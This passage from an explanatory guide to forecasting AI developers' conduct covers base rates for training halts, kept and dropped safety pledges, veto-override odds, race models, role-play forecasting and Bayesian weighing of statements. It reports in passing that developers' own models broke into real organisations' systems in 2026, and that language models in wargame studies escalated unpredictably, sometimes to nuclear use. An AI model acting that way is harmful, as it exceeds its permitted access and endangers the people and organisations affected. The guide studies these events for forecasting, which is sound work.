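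A gentler method is to give older months less weight. If a month's weight halves with each year that passes, the 45 months count as about 16.5. With no events, the chance of a halt in 2027 rises from 11% to 24%. If the September halt counts as an event (at 89% weight, because it is two months old), the chance is 53%. The one-year half-life is invented, and a forecaster should try several to see how much the estimate changes.

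The evidence that conditions have changed depends on whether the recent pauses were independent. There was no pause in the 41 months to July 2026, and then three were announced in the next four months. If those are three independent events, a constant rate is very hard to believe. If they are one episode, it would fall in the last four of the 45 months about 9% of the time by chance, which is only mild evidence of a change. It would be inconsistent to count one episode in the formula and then cite three pauses as proof that the earlier years no longer matter.

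The early years also deserve less weight because models can now break into real companies' systems, which gives developers a reason to halt that they didn't have in 2023. But the same companies are still competing for the same customers, so those years shouldn't be ignored.

### What happened to earlier pledges

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as outside testing and security, and nine more companies signed later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for public evidence from the companies, up to the end of 2024, that they had met each one. The average score was 53%, with Apple lowest at 13% and OpenAI highest at 83%. The three developers in the example question together scored 72 out of 90, or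 80%.

This figure only approximates how often companies kept their promises. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public documentation, and a company may have done the work without publishing it. Other scores were too generous. Companies that make no audio or images got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, because they had nothing to label. The items were also vague enough that the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of them.

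The variation between items is more useful than the average. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, 11 companies scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right, because three companies met two of the three items and the two others with any credit can have met only one each, which makes 8 out of 48. A forecaster asking whether a developer will keep a burdensome promise should therefore start well below 53%, though some companies may have scored zero because they keep their security measures secret.

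The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check. Companies promised to publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities require which safeguards or a halt, before a summit in Paris in February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. All twelve were signatories, so 60% of the signatories had published a framework, even though the promise required only a document.

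Publishing a framework doesn't bind a developer to keep it. Anthropic's had contained the best-known promise to stop. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, summarised it as a pledge to stop building models if their capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports instead. The reason given in Semafor's headline is competitive, since a company that pauses while level with its rivals falls behind them.

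OpenAI had moved in the same direction in April 2025, when it revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. So at least two of the three developers in the example question have made their safety requirements depend on what competitors do. This record is a reason to doubt that a developer will still have an unconditional pledge in two years.

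A developer's pledge to pause is limited evidence of whether it will halt. Anthropic announced no pause while its pledge was in force, from September 2023 to February 2026, but it paused some training within six months of dropping the pledge. The incidents of summer 2026 evidently mattered more than the text of the policy.

These counts don't show what the companies would have done without a pledge. Estimating that requires a comparison group, which some older industries provide. The US chemical industry adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care after the Bhopal gas disaster of 1984. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared the emissions of member and non-member companies and found that members were improving more slowly. They suggested that without penalties, such a programme attracts companies that want the reputation without the effort. AI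 developers may be different, because a handful of them attract intense scrutiny, but the finding is a good reason not to treat signing a pledge as evidence of better conduct.

Commentators also draw on single famous cases. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on limits to genetic engineering, as a success. It cites Boeing's concealment of the 737 Max's limitations as a failure of self-regulation under competition. Both cases are relevant, but they don't give a base rate, because people remember them for turning out dramatically well or badly, and nobody has listed the quieter cases in the same class.

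### Bills, vetoes and treaties

Government records go back much further. About 2% of the bills introduced in recent US Congresses became law, according to GovTrack, a website that tracks legislation. Starting from that rate guards against overestimating a newly announced bill's chances, but most bills never have serious backing, so one with sponsors from both parties deserves a higher starting estimate.

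AI bills also had a poor record. In June 2026 Transformer noted that efforts to regulate frontier safety at the federal level had so far produced no wins. It expected a serious bipartisan bill to stall, partly because House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a success before the midterm elections. That reason no longer applied after November, when Democrats won both chambers.

Sources differ on the size of the Democrats' majorities. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, gives at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. IBTimes UK's *AOC Warns Trump He Risks Looking 'Impotent' for Two Years* gave at least 255 and a projected 54 while some races were still open. A Senate minority can block most bills unless 60 senators vote to end debate, so Democrats would need four to six Republican votes. Wiblin thinks this is probably achievable for an AI bill. Overriding a veto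 by President Trump takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 to 13 Republican senators and perhaps 35 to 40 Republican representatives.

How often Congress has overridden vetoes depends heavily on the reference class. These counts are from Hindustan Times' *Trump says he will be ‘Mr Veto’*, except that the second row leaves out the 1,066 "pocket vetoes" in the Senate's records. Congress can't override a pocket veto, which occurs when the president doesn't sign a bill after Congress has adjourned.

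| Vetoes | Overridden | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All since 1789 | 112 of 2,599 | 4% |
| All except pocket vetoes | 112 of 1,533 | 7% |
| Trump, both terms so far | 1 of 12 | 8% |
| George W. Bush, 2007–08 | 4 of 11 | 36% |

Bush is the closest match in one respect, since he too had just lost both chambers in a midterm election. Congress overrode him on a water projects bill, a Medicare bill and the farm bill (twice), all of which sent money to voters in both parties' districts. But it failed to override him on war funding, which divided the parties. A strict AI law might resemble either kind of bill. Every row also has a selection problem, because presidents have reason to avoid vetoes they expect to lose, and Congress may soften a bill rather than send one that will fail.

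A new law needs several things to happen, and the base rates belong to different steps. Suppose, for illustration, that a binding AI safety bill has a 30% chance of passing both chambers and that Trump would veto it with 80% probability. With a 7% chance of an override, the bill becomes law with probability

$$0.30 \times (0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.07) \approx 7.7\%$$

and with Bush's 36% the answer is about 15%. The fivefold difference in override rates only doubles the final number, because much of the chance comes from Trump not vetoing the bill at all. This does happen. Dorf (2026), in *What Can Congressional Democrats Accomplish While Trump Has a Veto?*, notes that Trump let a bipartisan housing bill become law without his signature earlier in the year. Congress can also attach AI provisions to bills that fund the government, which are costly to veto. A question about "an AI law" should therefore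 say whether a clause in the annual defence bill counts.

For agreements between rival powers, the obvious reference class is nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union, or later Russia, signed eight main agreements limiting their nuclear weapons between 1972 and 2010. Half of them either never entered into force (SALT II and START II) or ended after the United States withdrew (the ABM and INF treaties).

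The choice of years again makes a large difference to the estimate. Two of the agreements were signed on the same day, which leaves seven signing dates. For 1972 to 2025, excluding the first date because it starts the period, the formula gives an 11% chance of a new agreement in any one year. For 2011 to 2025, when there were none, it gives 3%. This lower figure is slightly biased, because the period was chosen to begin just after a treaty. The 6% on Manifold for a US–Chinese agreement on frontier AI research, with about ten months to run, is within that range. However, the superpowers had been building nuclear weapons for over two decades before they first agreed to limit them, and AI is much newer.

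### Events with no precedent

Some critics think base rates don't work for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that human extinction caused by AI has no reference class. People have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. They say that a probability without such a basis is a guess, even though it looks like a measurement.

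They restrict this claim to existential risk and describe it as a matter of degree. An insurer's estimate of someone's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it uses for comparison. The choice of comparison matters more for political events. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had done so, but a Greek exit could still be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

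Their criterion is how closely the process behind the new event resembles the process behind the old ones. By that standard, past cases are a fair guide to most questions about conduct. If a developer halts training in 2027, much the same boards and executives will make the decision, under much the same pressures, as in the pauses of 2026. The objection applies in a weaker form to the years before 2026, and giving older months less weight is a crude way to allow for it.

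The objection applies fully to questions about how companies and governments will act in a world unlike the present one. One such question is whether the US government will take control of an AI developer by 2030 to prevent a catastrophe. Wartime seizures of factories, bank rescues and the ordinary history of software companies would give very different base rates, and there is no good argument for using any of them. The same problem arises in forecasting a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence, or how a company will behave once AI systems do nearly all of its research.

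A forecaster can check which situation applies by looking at the spread. For the example question, the counts ran from 11% to 56%. That range is wide, but it rules out both 1% and 95%, which a confident insider might well have given. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that the outside view doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast but gives some protection against completely unrealistic ones. If the plausible classes instead give rates from one in ten thousand to one in two, counting has ruled out almost nothing, and the forecaster should say so when giving a number.

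## Predicting how rivals will respond: game theory, analogies and role-play

Developers consider their rivals when deciding whether to halt, but a base rate only measures how often halts happen in the industry. A forecaster who could work out how rivals respond to each other might therefore improve on the base rate. People have tried to do this with mathematical models, comparisons to past conflicts, and role-play by volunteers.

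### A game between two developers

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement to slow down together is very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange because it describes a game in which each side wants to stop only if the other does.

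Suppose that Alder and Birch, the invented developers from the earlier example, must each decide whether to halt training after a scare. The payoffs below are also invented. Higher numbers are better, and Alder's payoff comes first.

| | Birch halts | Birch continues |
|---|---|---|
| Alder halts | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Alder continues | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In a Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by changing only their own choice. This game has two obvious equilibria. One is that both developers halt, since a developer that continued alone would see its payoff drop from 4 to 3. The other is that both continue, since a developer that halted alone would drop from 2 to 0. Both developers prefer the first equilibrium, but neither can bring it about alone.

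Alder's best choice depends on how much it trusts Birch. If Alder thinks Birch will halt with probability $p$, halting is worth $4p$ to Alder and continuing is worth $3p+2(1-p)=2+p$. Halting is better only when $p$ is above two thirds, so Alder may well continue even if it thinks Birch will *probably* halt.

There is also an equilibrium in which each developer halts at random with probability two thirds. Using this number as the forecast would be a mistake, because it is the probability that leaves the other side indifferent between halting and continuing, and it moves the wrong way when the payoffs change. If continuing alone became more profitable, worth 3.5 instead of 3, the equilibrium probability of halting would rise to 80%.

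Small changes to the payoffs can also remove one of the two obvious equilibria:

| Change to the payoffs | What happens in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Continuing alone is worth 5 | Both continue |
| None | Both halt, or both continue |
| Each gets −1 if both continue | Both halt |

The top row is a strict prisoner's dilemma. In the bottom row, it is so dangerous for both developers to continue that each does better by halting, regardless of what its rival does. A forecaster who knew the payoffs could make a confident prediction in either case. The middle row, which fits what Hassabis and Amodei said, is harder to predict.

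### Why knowing more about rivals can raise the risk

Developers that keep building AI also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a race between $n$ teams to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

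A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival's AI works, where $e$ measures enmity. At $e=1$, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning goes up by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and each extra win is worth $se$ to it. But it would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in those cases it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

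$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, $e=1$ and $\mu=1$, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of a disaster is 50%.

Armstrong and colleagues then let each team know its own capability, and finally let every team know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
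|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu=2$, $e=1$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| $\mu=2$, $e=0.5$ | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| $\mu=0.5$, $e=0.5$ | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to compensate, whereas a team that knows nothing expects an average chance of winning and has more to lose. When capabilities are public, the leader bases its safety level on its margin over the next team. At $e=1$, the leader can't set its safety level above its lead without risking defeat, because a desperate rival might take no precautions. A leader that is ahead by 0.2 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster.

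This result depends on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, add luck to the model. In their model, teams that learn they are close together still cut corners, but teams that learn they are far apart compete less. The more luck matters, the more the second effect outweighs the first, and public knowledge then often becomes safer than private knowledge. The original ranking holds only when small leads are nearly decisive.

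This makes the gap between developers worth tracking. News that Google DeepMind has caught up with OpenAI is a reason to expect both to shorten their safety tests. That reason is weaker if a small lead at any one moment does little to decide who wins. This may be the more realistic assumption, since the lead has changed hands several times.

### When racing and pacing are both stable

In that model, teams choose once and can't react. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time, from 0 (paused) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

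A firm that races always advances at full speed. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it. Once the firms are level and safety research has caught up, they advance together at speed $g$. A firm's profits grow at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrink at rate $\beta$ with its rival's, where $\alpha > \beta$.

The arithmetic is easiest if the risk is a constant $\lambda$ per unit of time whenever the leader is ahead of safety research. If both firms race, profits grow at $\alpha-\beta$ and the firms run the risk $\lambda$. If both pace, profits grow at only $g(\alpha-\beta)$ but there is no risk. Racing together is therefore better for both when

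$$\lambda<(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

Now take a leader whose rival will race regardless. Slowing to speed $g$ costs it $(1-g)\alpha$ in growth and saves it $\lambda$ in risk for as long as it stays in front. It will keep racing if

$$\lambda\le(1-g)\alpha$$

These are the two cutoffs in the paper's main theorem. With $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ and $g=0.5$, they are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing isn't. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't. Between them, both are. (When the risk grows with the distance from safety research, a weighted figure that the authors call the effective hazard takes the place of $\lambda$.)

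The region with two equilibria exists because a firm loses $\alpha$ by slowing down but gets $\beta$ back if its rival slows down too. The more one developer's progress hurts the other's business, the wider this region is.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, inside the region. A firm with a small lead can race at once, or slow down until its rival catches up and then race. If the rival races throughout, racing at once earns the leader 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit, about 1.5% more than the 0.3396 it earns by slowing down first. With the same danger and capabilities, but a rival expected to pace after catching up, slowing down is part of an equilibrium that leaves both firms permanently safe.

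Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because firms that pace then give up less growth. At $g=0.9$, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Firms that care more about the distant future are also more inclined to pace when the risk grows with distance from safety.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm's internal progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, it can race unnoticed and build a lead before its rival reacts. Between the cutoffs, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. With the numbers above, the longest delay it can survive is about 0.61 units of time at a constant risk of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a risk of 0.6. (These units don't correspond to months or years.) Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

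In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model, the same economists study how trust affects a race between two firms. Stopping is permanent, and each firm suspects that the other might be the kind that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria, and at high trust two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped than stop first.

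### What a forecaster can take from the models

The models are most useful as a guide to which news matters:

| What to watch | Example | Effect on the chance of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Danger as the developers see it | A developer's own model causes an incident | Raises it |
| Business lost by slowing alone | Customers can switch to a rival within days | Lowers it |
| Closeness of the race | Two developers release equally capable models | Lowers it if small leads are decisive |
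| Hidden progress | Internal models are far ahead of public ones | Lowers it |
| Trust | A rival matched an earlier pause | Raises it |

They are much less useful for producing the probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the industry is in the racing-only region, a 40% chance that both outcomes are possible and a 10% chance that only pacing is. The theory then puts the chance of pacing anywhere from 10% to 50%, depending on what happens in the middle region. The equations can't narrow this range, because developers in that region pace if they expect each other to, and those expectations come from history, personal relationships, public statements and other things that the models leave out.

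A forecaster can easily hide this gap by picking whichever equilibrium seems natural. Someone worried about the race will say that theory predicts racing, while someone who has just read Amodei's call for pacing will say that it predicts restraint, and both can cite the same theorem.

Pacing also wouldn't resolve the example question Yes, because two firms that pace perfectly are still training, just more slowly.

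### An experiment with paid volunteers

The models assume that developers calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people actually choose. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 338 of them, in 172 pairs. In every round, each player, acting as a company, chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half.

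Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in each round. A player got 2.4 points for Unsafe against Safe, 2 if both chose Unsafe, 1 if both chose Safe and 0.6 for Safe against Unsafe. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end got 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. But the winner could then lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

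The data did not support the main predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time both when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%. Their attitude to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices either. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This difference was small to moderate and just reached statistical significance.

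The payoffs may explain why the jump from 60% to 90% had so little effect. In a nine-round game between two players who always choose Safe, each earns 59 points. If one of them plays Unsafe once, that player wins and has 110.4 points before any setback. Even at the harshest setting, the chance of a setback is only 10%, so the expected payoff is about 99. This payoff rule is very similar to the assumption that Emery and colleagues criticised, since a player with a tiny lead takes the whole prize.

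The evidence for the claim about falling behind is a good deal weaker than the paper's title implies. It comes from analyses that the researchers chose after seeing these results. In their fullest regression, being one step further behind would raise a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from, say, 50% to about 57% if both players had just chosen Safe ($p=0.048$). When they left out the player's first-round choice, the effect was a bit smaller and no longer significant ($p=0.113$). In two simpler regressions, players who were *ahead* chose Unsafe slightly more often, though not significantly so.

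The rival's last move was a better predictor. In the fullest regression, a player with an otherwise 50% chance of choosing Unsafe had about a 65% chance if the opponent had just chosen it ($p=0.002$). In another analysis, which allowed some pairs to be more reckless overall than others, the estimate was less than half as large as in the comparable regression and was not quite statistically significant ($p=0.057$), so some of the apparent copying may come from differences between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han caution against treating the associations as causal.

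Neither the 56% nor the 64% is a suitable base rate for companies. Participants got £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn at most £5 more, and the prize for winning the race was worth £2. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a real disaster would harm many others. The players were anonymous and had no customers, regulators or board. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't measure how much competition added to the risk-taking.

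The tendency to match a rival's last move is more likely to carry over, because people do something similar in many repeated games. Anthropic's decision to pause some training in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI had done so, fits this pattern. But both were also reacting to break-ins by their own models, and either might have paused without the other. A forecaster could reasonably raise the chance that one developer pauses after another has, but the experiment is little help in deciding by how much.

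### Structured analogies

People often forecast a conflict using whichever past case comes to mind. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, turned this habit into a procedure. Experts read a description of the situation and list similar cases they know of. They rate how similar each case is and match its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the present one. An administrator, rather than the experts, then derives the forecast, for instance from the outcome of the case rated most similar.

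Suppose the question is what Google DeepMind would do if OpenAI halted all training after an incident in 2027. The options are to halt too, to pause some training, or to carry on. An invented expert might fill in the form like this:

| Past case | Similarity out of 10 | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, after OpenAI's pause in August 2026 | 8 | Pause some training |
| Waymo, after Uber stopped testing self-driving cars following a fatal crash in 2018 | 6 | Carry on |
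| Aviation regulators, after China grounded the Boeing 737 Max in 2019 | 3 | Halt |

The administrator would forecast that Google DeepMind pauses some training. Dividing each rating by the total of 17 gives 47%, 35% and 18%, but these percentages would restate the expert's impressions, and this is not a tested method for getting probabilities.

Separating the ratings from the forecast makes it harder for experts to start with a conclusion and find a case to support it, though they can still do so by leaving cases out. In this procedure, unlike in a base-rate count, a few close cases can outweigh many distant ones, so it suits situations for which nobody has a long list of cases.

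### Simulated interaction

The other method is to have people play the parties. Green (2005) calls this simulated interaction in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*. The organiser writes short descriptions of the situation and each role, and lists decisions the parties might reach. Volunteers each take a role, meet, and negotiate or argue as they think their character would. The organiser repeats the exercise with new groups, records each group's decision, and uses the most common one as the forecast.

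A role-play of a possible halt might include a developer's chief executive, its head of safety, a large investor, a rival's chief executive and a government official. It would begin the morning after an incident. The investor could threaten to withdraw money, the rival could offer to stop as well, and the developer's chief executive would have to decide whether to believe the offer.

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, suggest that conflicts are too complicated for a lone forecaster to imagine well, because the parties act and react many times and change as they do so. In a role-play, the players act out this sequence. They don't need to know game theory, and in these studies they were students.

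### The tests on eight real conflicts

Green and Armstrong tested these methods on the same eight real conflicts, including a 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates, a hostile bid by one American telephone company for another, a nurses' strike and a protest by Dutch artists who wanted public money. The conflicts were either obscure or disguised, and the researchers excluded answers from anyone who recognised one. Forecasters chose from a list of three to six possible decisions.

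The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts, with the figures for unaided experts from Green and Armstrong and the others from Green:

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided experts | Game theorists | Role-play by students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17 | 10 | 6 | 29 |
| Football players' pay | 25 | 18 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker and supermarkets | 33 | 38 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
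| Disputed investment | 33 | 36 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's grievance | 25 | 31 | 43 | 60 |
| Euphrates water | 33 | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' strike | 33 | 73 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 31 | 62 |

Forecasts made with structured analogies were correct 46% of the time on average, between the results for unaided experts and role-players. Green and Armstrong report that experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one got 60% of their forecasts right. Working with other people didn't improve accuracy.

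Few people would have expected this ranking. Before giving talks on the subject, the researchers asked 77 people, including academics, students and conflict managers, how accurate they expected each method to be. The typical answer was 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-playing novices.

Forecasters with more experience were no more accurate. Game theorists with less than five years' experience were right 38% of the time, and those with more were right 29% of the time. For the other experts, the figures were 36% and 29%. Game theorists who spent longer on a forecast did no better either.

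The game theorists' poor results don't show that the race models are wrong, because they were giving their own forecasts from written descriptions, often in under 40 minutes, which tests game theorists more than any particular model. Game theorists also disagree about whether their subject can forecast individual cases. Green quotes Robert Wilson of Stanford, who said that game theory offers no specific answer to any specific situation, only a list of things to take into account. The table of variables above should be used much as Wilson describes.

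Green and Armstrong tested a form of the outside view, discussed in the previous section, by asking some students to imagine 100 similar situations and say in how many of them each decision would occur. Kahneman and Tversky's work suggested that this would help, but these students picked the right decision 33% of the time, the same as students who simply chose the decision they thought most likely. Imagining similar situations therefore doesn't seem to be an adequate replacement for finding real ones.

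### How far to trust these results

Eight conflicts is a small sample, even with 105 role-play forecasts, because the ten or so groups that played the same conflict are not independent evidence that the method works on conflicts in general. Role-play beat the game theorists in all eight, which would happen by luck one time in 256 if each were equally likely to do better on any given conflict. This is good evidence that role-play was better on conflicts like these, but much weaker evidence of how large its advantage would be elsewhere.

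Green's 2005 study was partly a replication of his earlier one, using three new conflicts that suited game theorists better. Role-play was right 63% of the time on the new conflicts and 61% on the old ones, while game theorists were right 39% and 26% of the time. The result therefore held up on new conflicts. But Green ran both studies in the same way, so a replication by researchers with no stake in the method would be stronger evidence.

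The fixed list of answers makes the task easier than real forecasting, because whoever wrote the lists for these conflicts could make sure they included the true outcome. In 2025, someone listing what OpenAI might do after an incident could well have written "halt", "delay the release" and "carry on", and missed the partial pause that it chose in August 2026.

The studies also measured how often the chosen answer was right, not calibration. If 6 of 10 groups decide to halt, the real chance of a halt may not be 60%. Even if the share of groups did match the real chance, ten groups would be too few to measure a small probability. If the true chance of some decision is 2%, there is an 82% chance that none of the ten groups will make it ($0.98^{10}\approx0.82$).

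The 60% figure for experts with good analogies also needs careful interpretation. Those experts may have done better because of the procedure, or because people who know a similar case first-hand are better informed about that kind of conflict. Either way, very few people have direct experience of a developer halting its training.

### Policy games and wargames played by language models

In Intelligence Rising, a game about AI competition, participants play governments and AI companies over several simulated years of technical progress. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who had run 43 of these games. It describes recurring patterns, including destabilising races, fragile international agreements, and crises that suddenly change the course of play.

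The designers built the game to teach people about AI governance and explore possible futures, so the 43 games shouldn't be treated as simulated interactions in Green's sense. The rules include assumptions about how fast AI advances and how dangerous it is, so a race that breaks out in most games may partly reflect the rules. The games also cover years of invented history, which makes them hard to score. A forecaster can still use them to find possibilities that a list of options has missed.

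Language models can play such games thousands of times at little cost. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models, each playing eight invented countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions.

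Neither study checked the play against what a real government went on to do, and matching human players is only an indirect test. The models in them are also more than two years old, and newer ones may behave quite differently. Running a game a thousand times averages out chance but does not remove bias. If a model escalates too readily, or has learned from stories in its training data that AI companies never stop, the results will be precise but wrong. A sensible first step would be to have language models play Green's eight conflicts, although their training data may include the outcomes.

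### A second route to the example question

These methods are better at answering "what would they do if this happened?" than "will this happen in 2027?". It therefore makes sense to split the example question in two. As an illustration, suppose there is a 60% chance that at least one of the three developers has a serious incident in 2027, such as a model breaking into another organisation's systems. If there is one, the chance of a qualifying halt is 30%. If there isn't, it is 5%. Then

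$$0.60\times0.30+0.40\times0.05=0.20$$

The 30% chance of a halt after an incident depends on whether the developer expects its rivals to stop too. There might be a 40% chance that it does. It might then halt with a probability of 60% if it expects them to stop and 10% if it doesn't, which gives $0.4\times0.6+0.6\times0.1=0.30$. If an agreement to match each other's halts raised the 40% to 70%, the chance of a halt after an incident would rise to 45%, and the answer to the whole question would rise to 29%.

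A role-play could supply the 30% directly if 3 of 10 groups decided on a full halt. But with so few groups, that result would be statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the final answer could lie anywhere between 6% and 41%.

The 20% estimate is lower than the 30% from counting because it allows for a developer that has a serious incident but stops only some of its training, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in the summer of 2026. The count included the 2026 pauses as one halt of the kind being forecast.

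## Weighing statements, actions and leaks as evidence

The 30% estimate for the example question comes from counting halts, so it leaves out almost everything else that developers say and do. To use that information, a forecaster has to decide how much each item should raise or lower the estimate.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't. A probability of 30% is odds of $0.30/0.70\approx0.43$. For a claim $H$ and a piece of evidence $E$, Bayes' theorem gives

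$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid\text{not }H)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose the chief executive of Alder, the invented developer from earlier examples, says that Alder would stop training if its models became too dangerous. If Alder is going to halt next year, the chief executive might be 90% likely to say this. But a chief executive with no such plans might be 75% likely to say it too, because the public likes to hear it. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.2, which raises a 30% forecast of a halt to only 34%. Forecasters can easily forget the second probability and treat a statement as strong evidence merely because it fits the outcome they are considering.

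Silence can be evidence too. If a halt were coming, there might be a 60% chance of having heard nothing about it yet, compared with 90% if none were coming. Hearing nothing would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.67 and lower the probability of a halt from 30% to 22%.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if it requires no sacrifice from the sender, binds nobody and can't be checked. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) gives the standard model, in which one party has private information and another must act on what the first says.

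Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants to set restrictions at that level, and the developer wants them 0.1 lower. The developer can't credibly report the exact figure, because it would always understate it. But it can credibly send one of two messages, "dangerous" for anything above 0.7 and "fairly safe" for anything below. The regulator responds with the middle of each range, 0.85 or 0.35. A developer whose model is at 0.7 wants restrictions of 0.6, which is halfway between the two responses, so it has no reason to lie, and neither does a developer whose model is at any other level.

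In this example, the regulator learns much more from "dangerous", an admission against the developer's interest, than from "fairly safe", because "dangerous" narrows the danger to a range 0.3 wide instead of 0.7. If the developer wanted restrictions at least 0.25 lower than the regulator did, the developer's statements would convey nothing.

Wanting to coordinate doesn't always make talk credible. In the game between Alder and Birch in the previous section, both would rather halt together than race. But Alder gains if Birch halts even when Alder plans to continue (it gets 3 instead of 2). Alder would therefore promise to halt whether or not it meant to, so Birch learns nothing from the promise. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this argument about such games.

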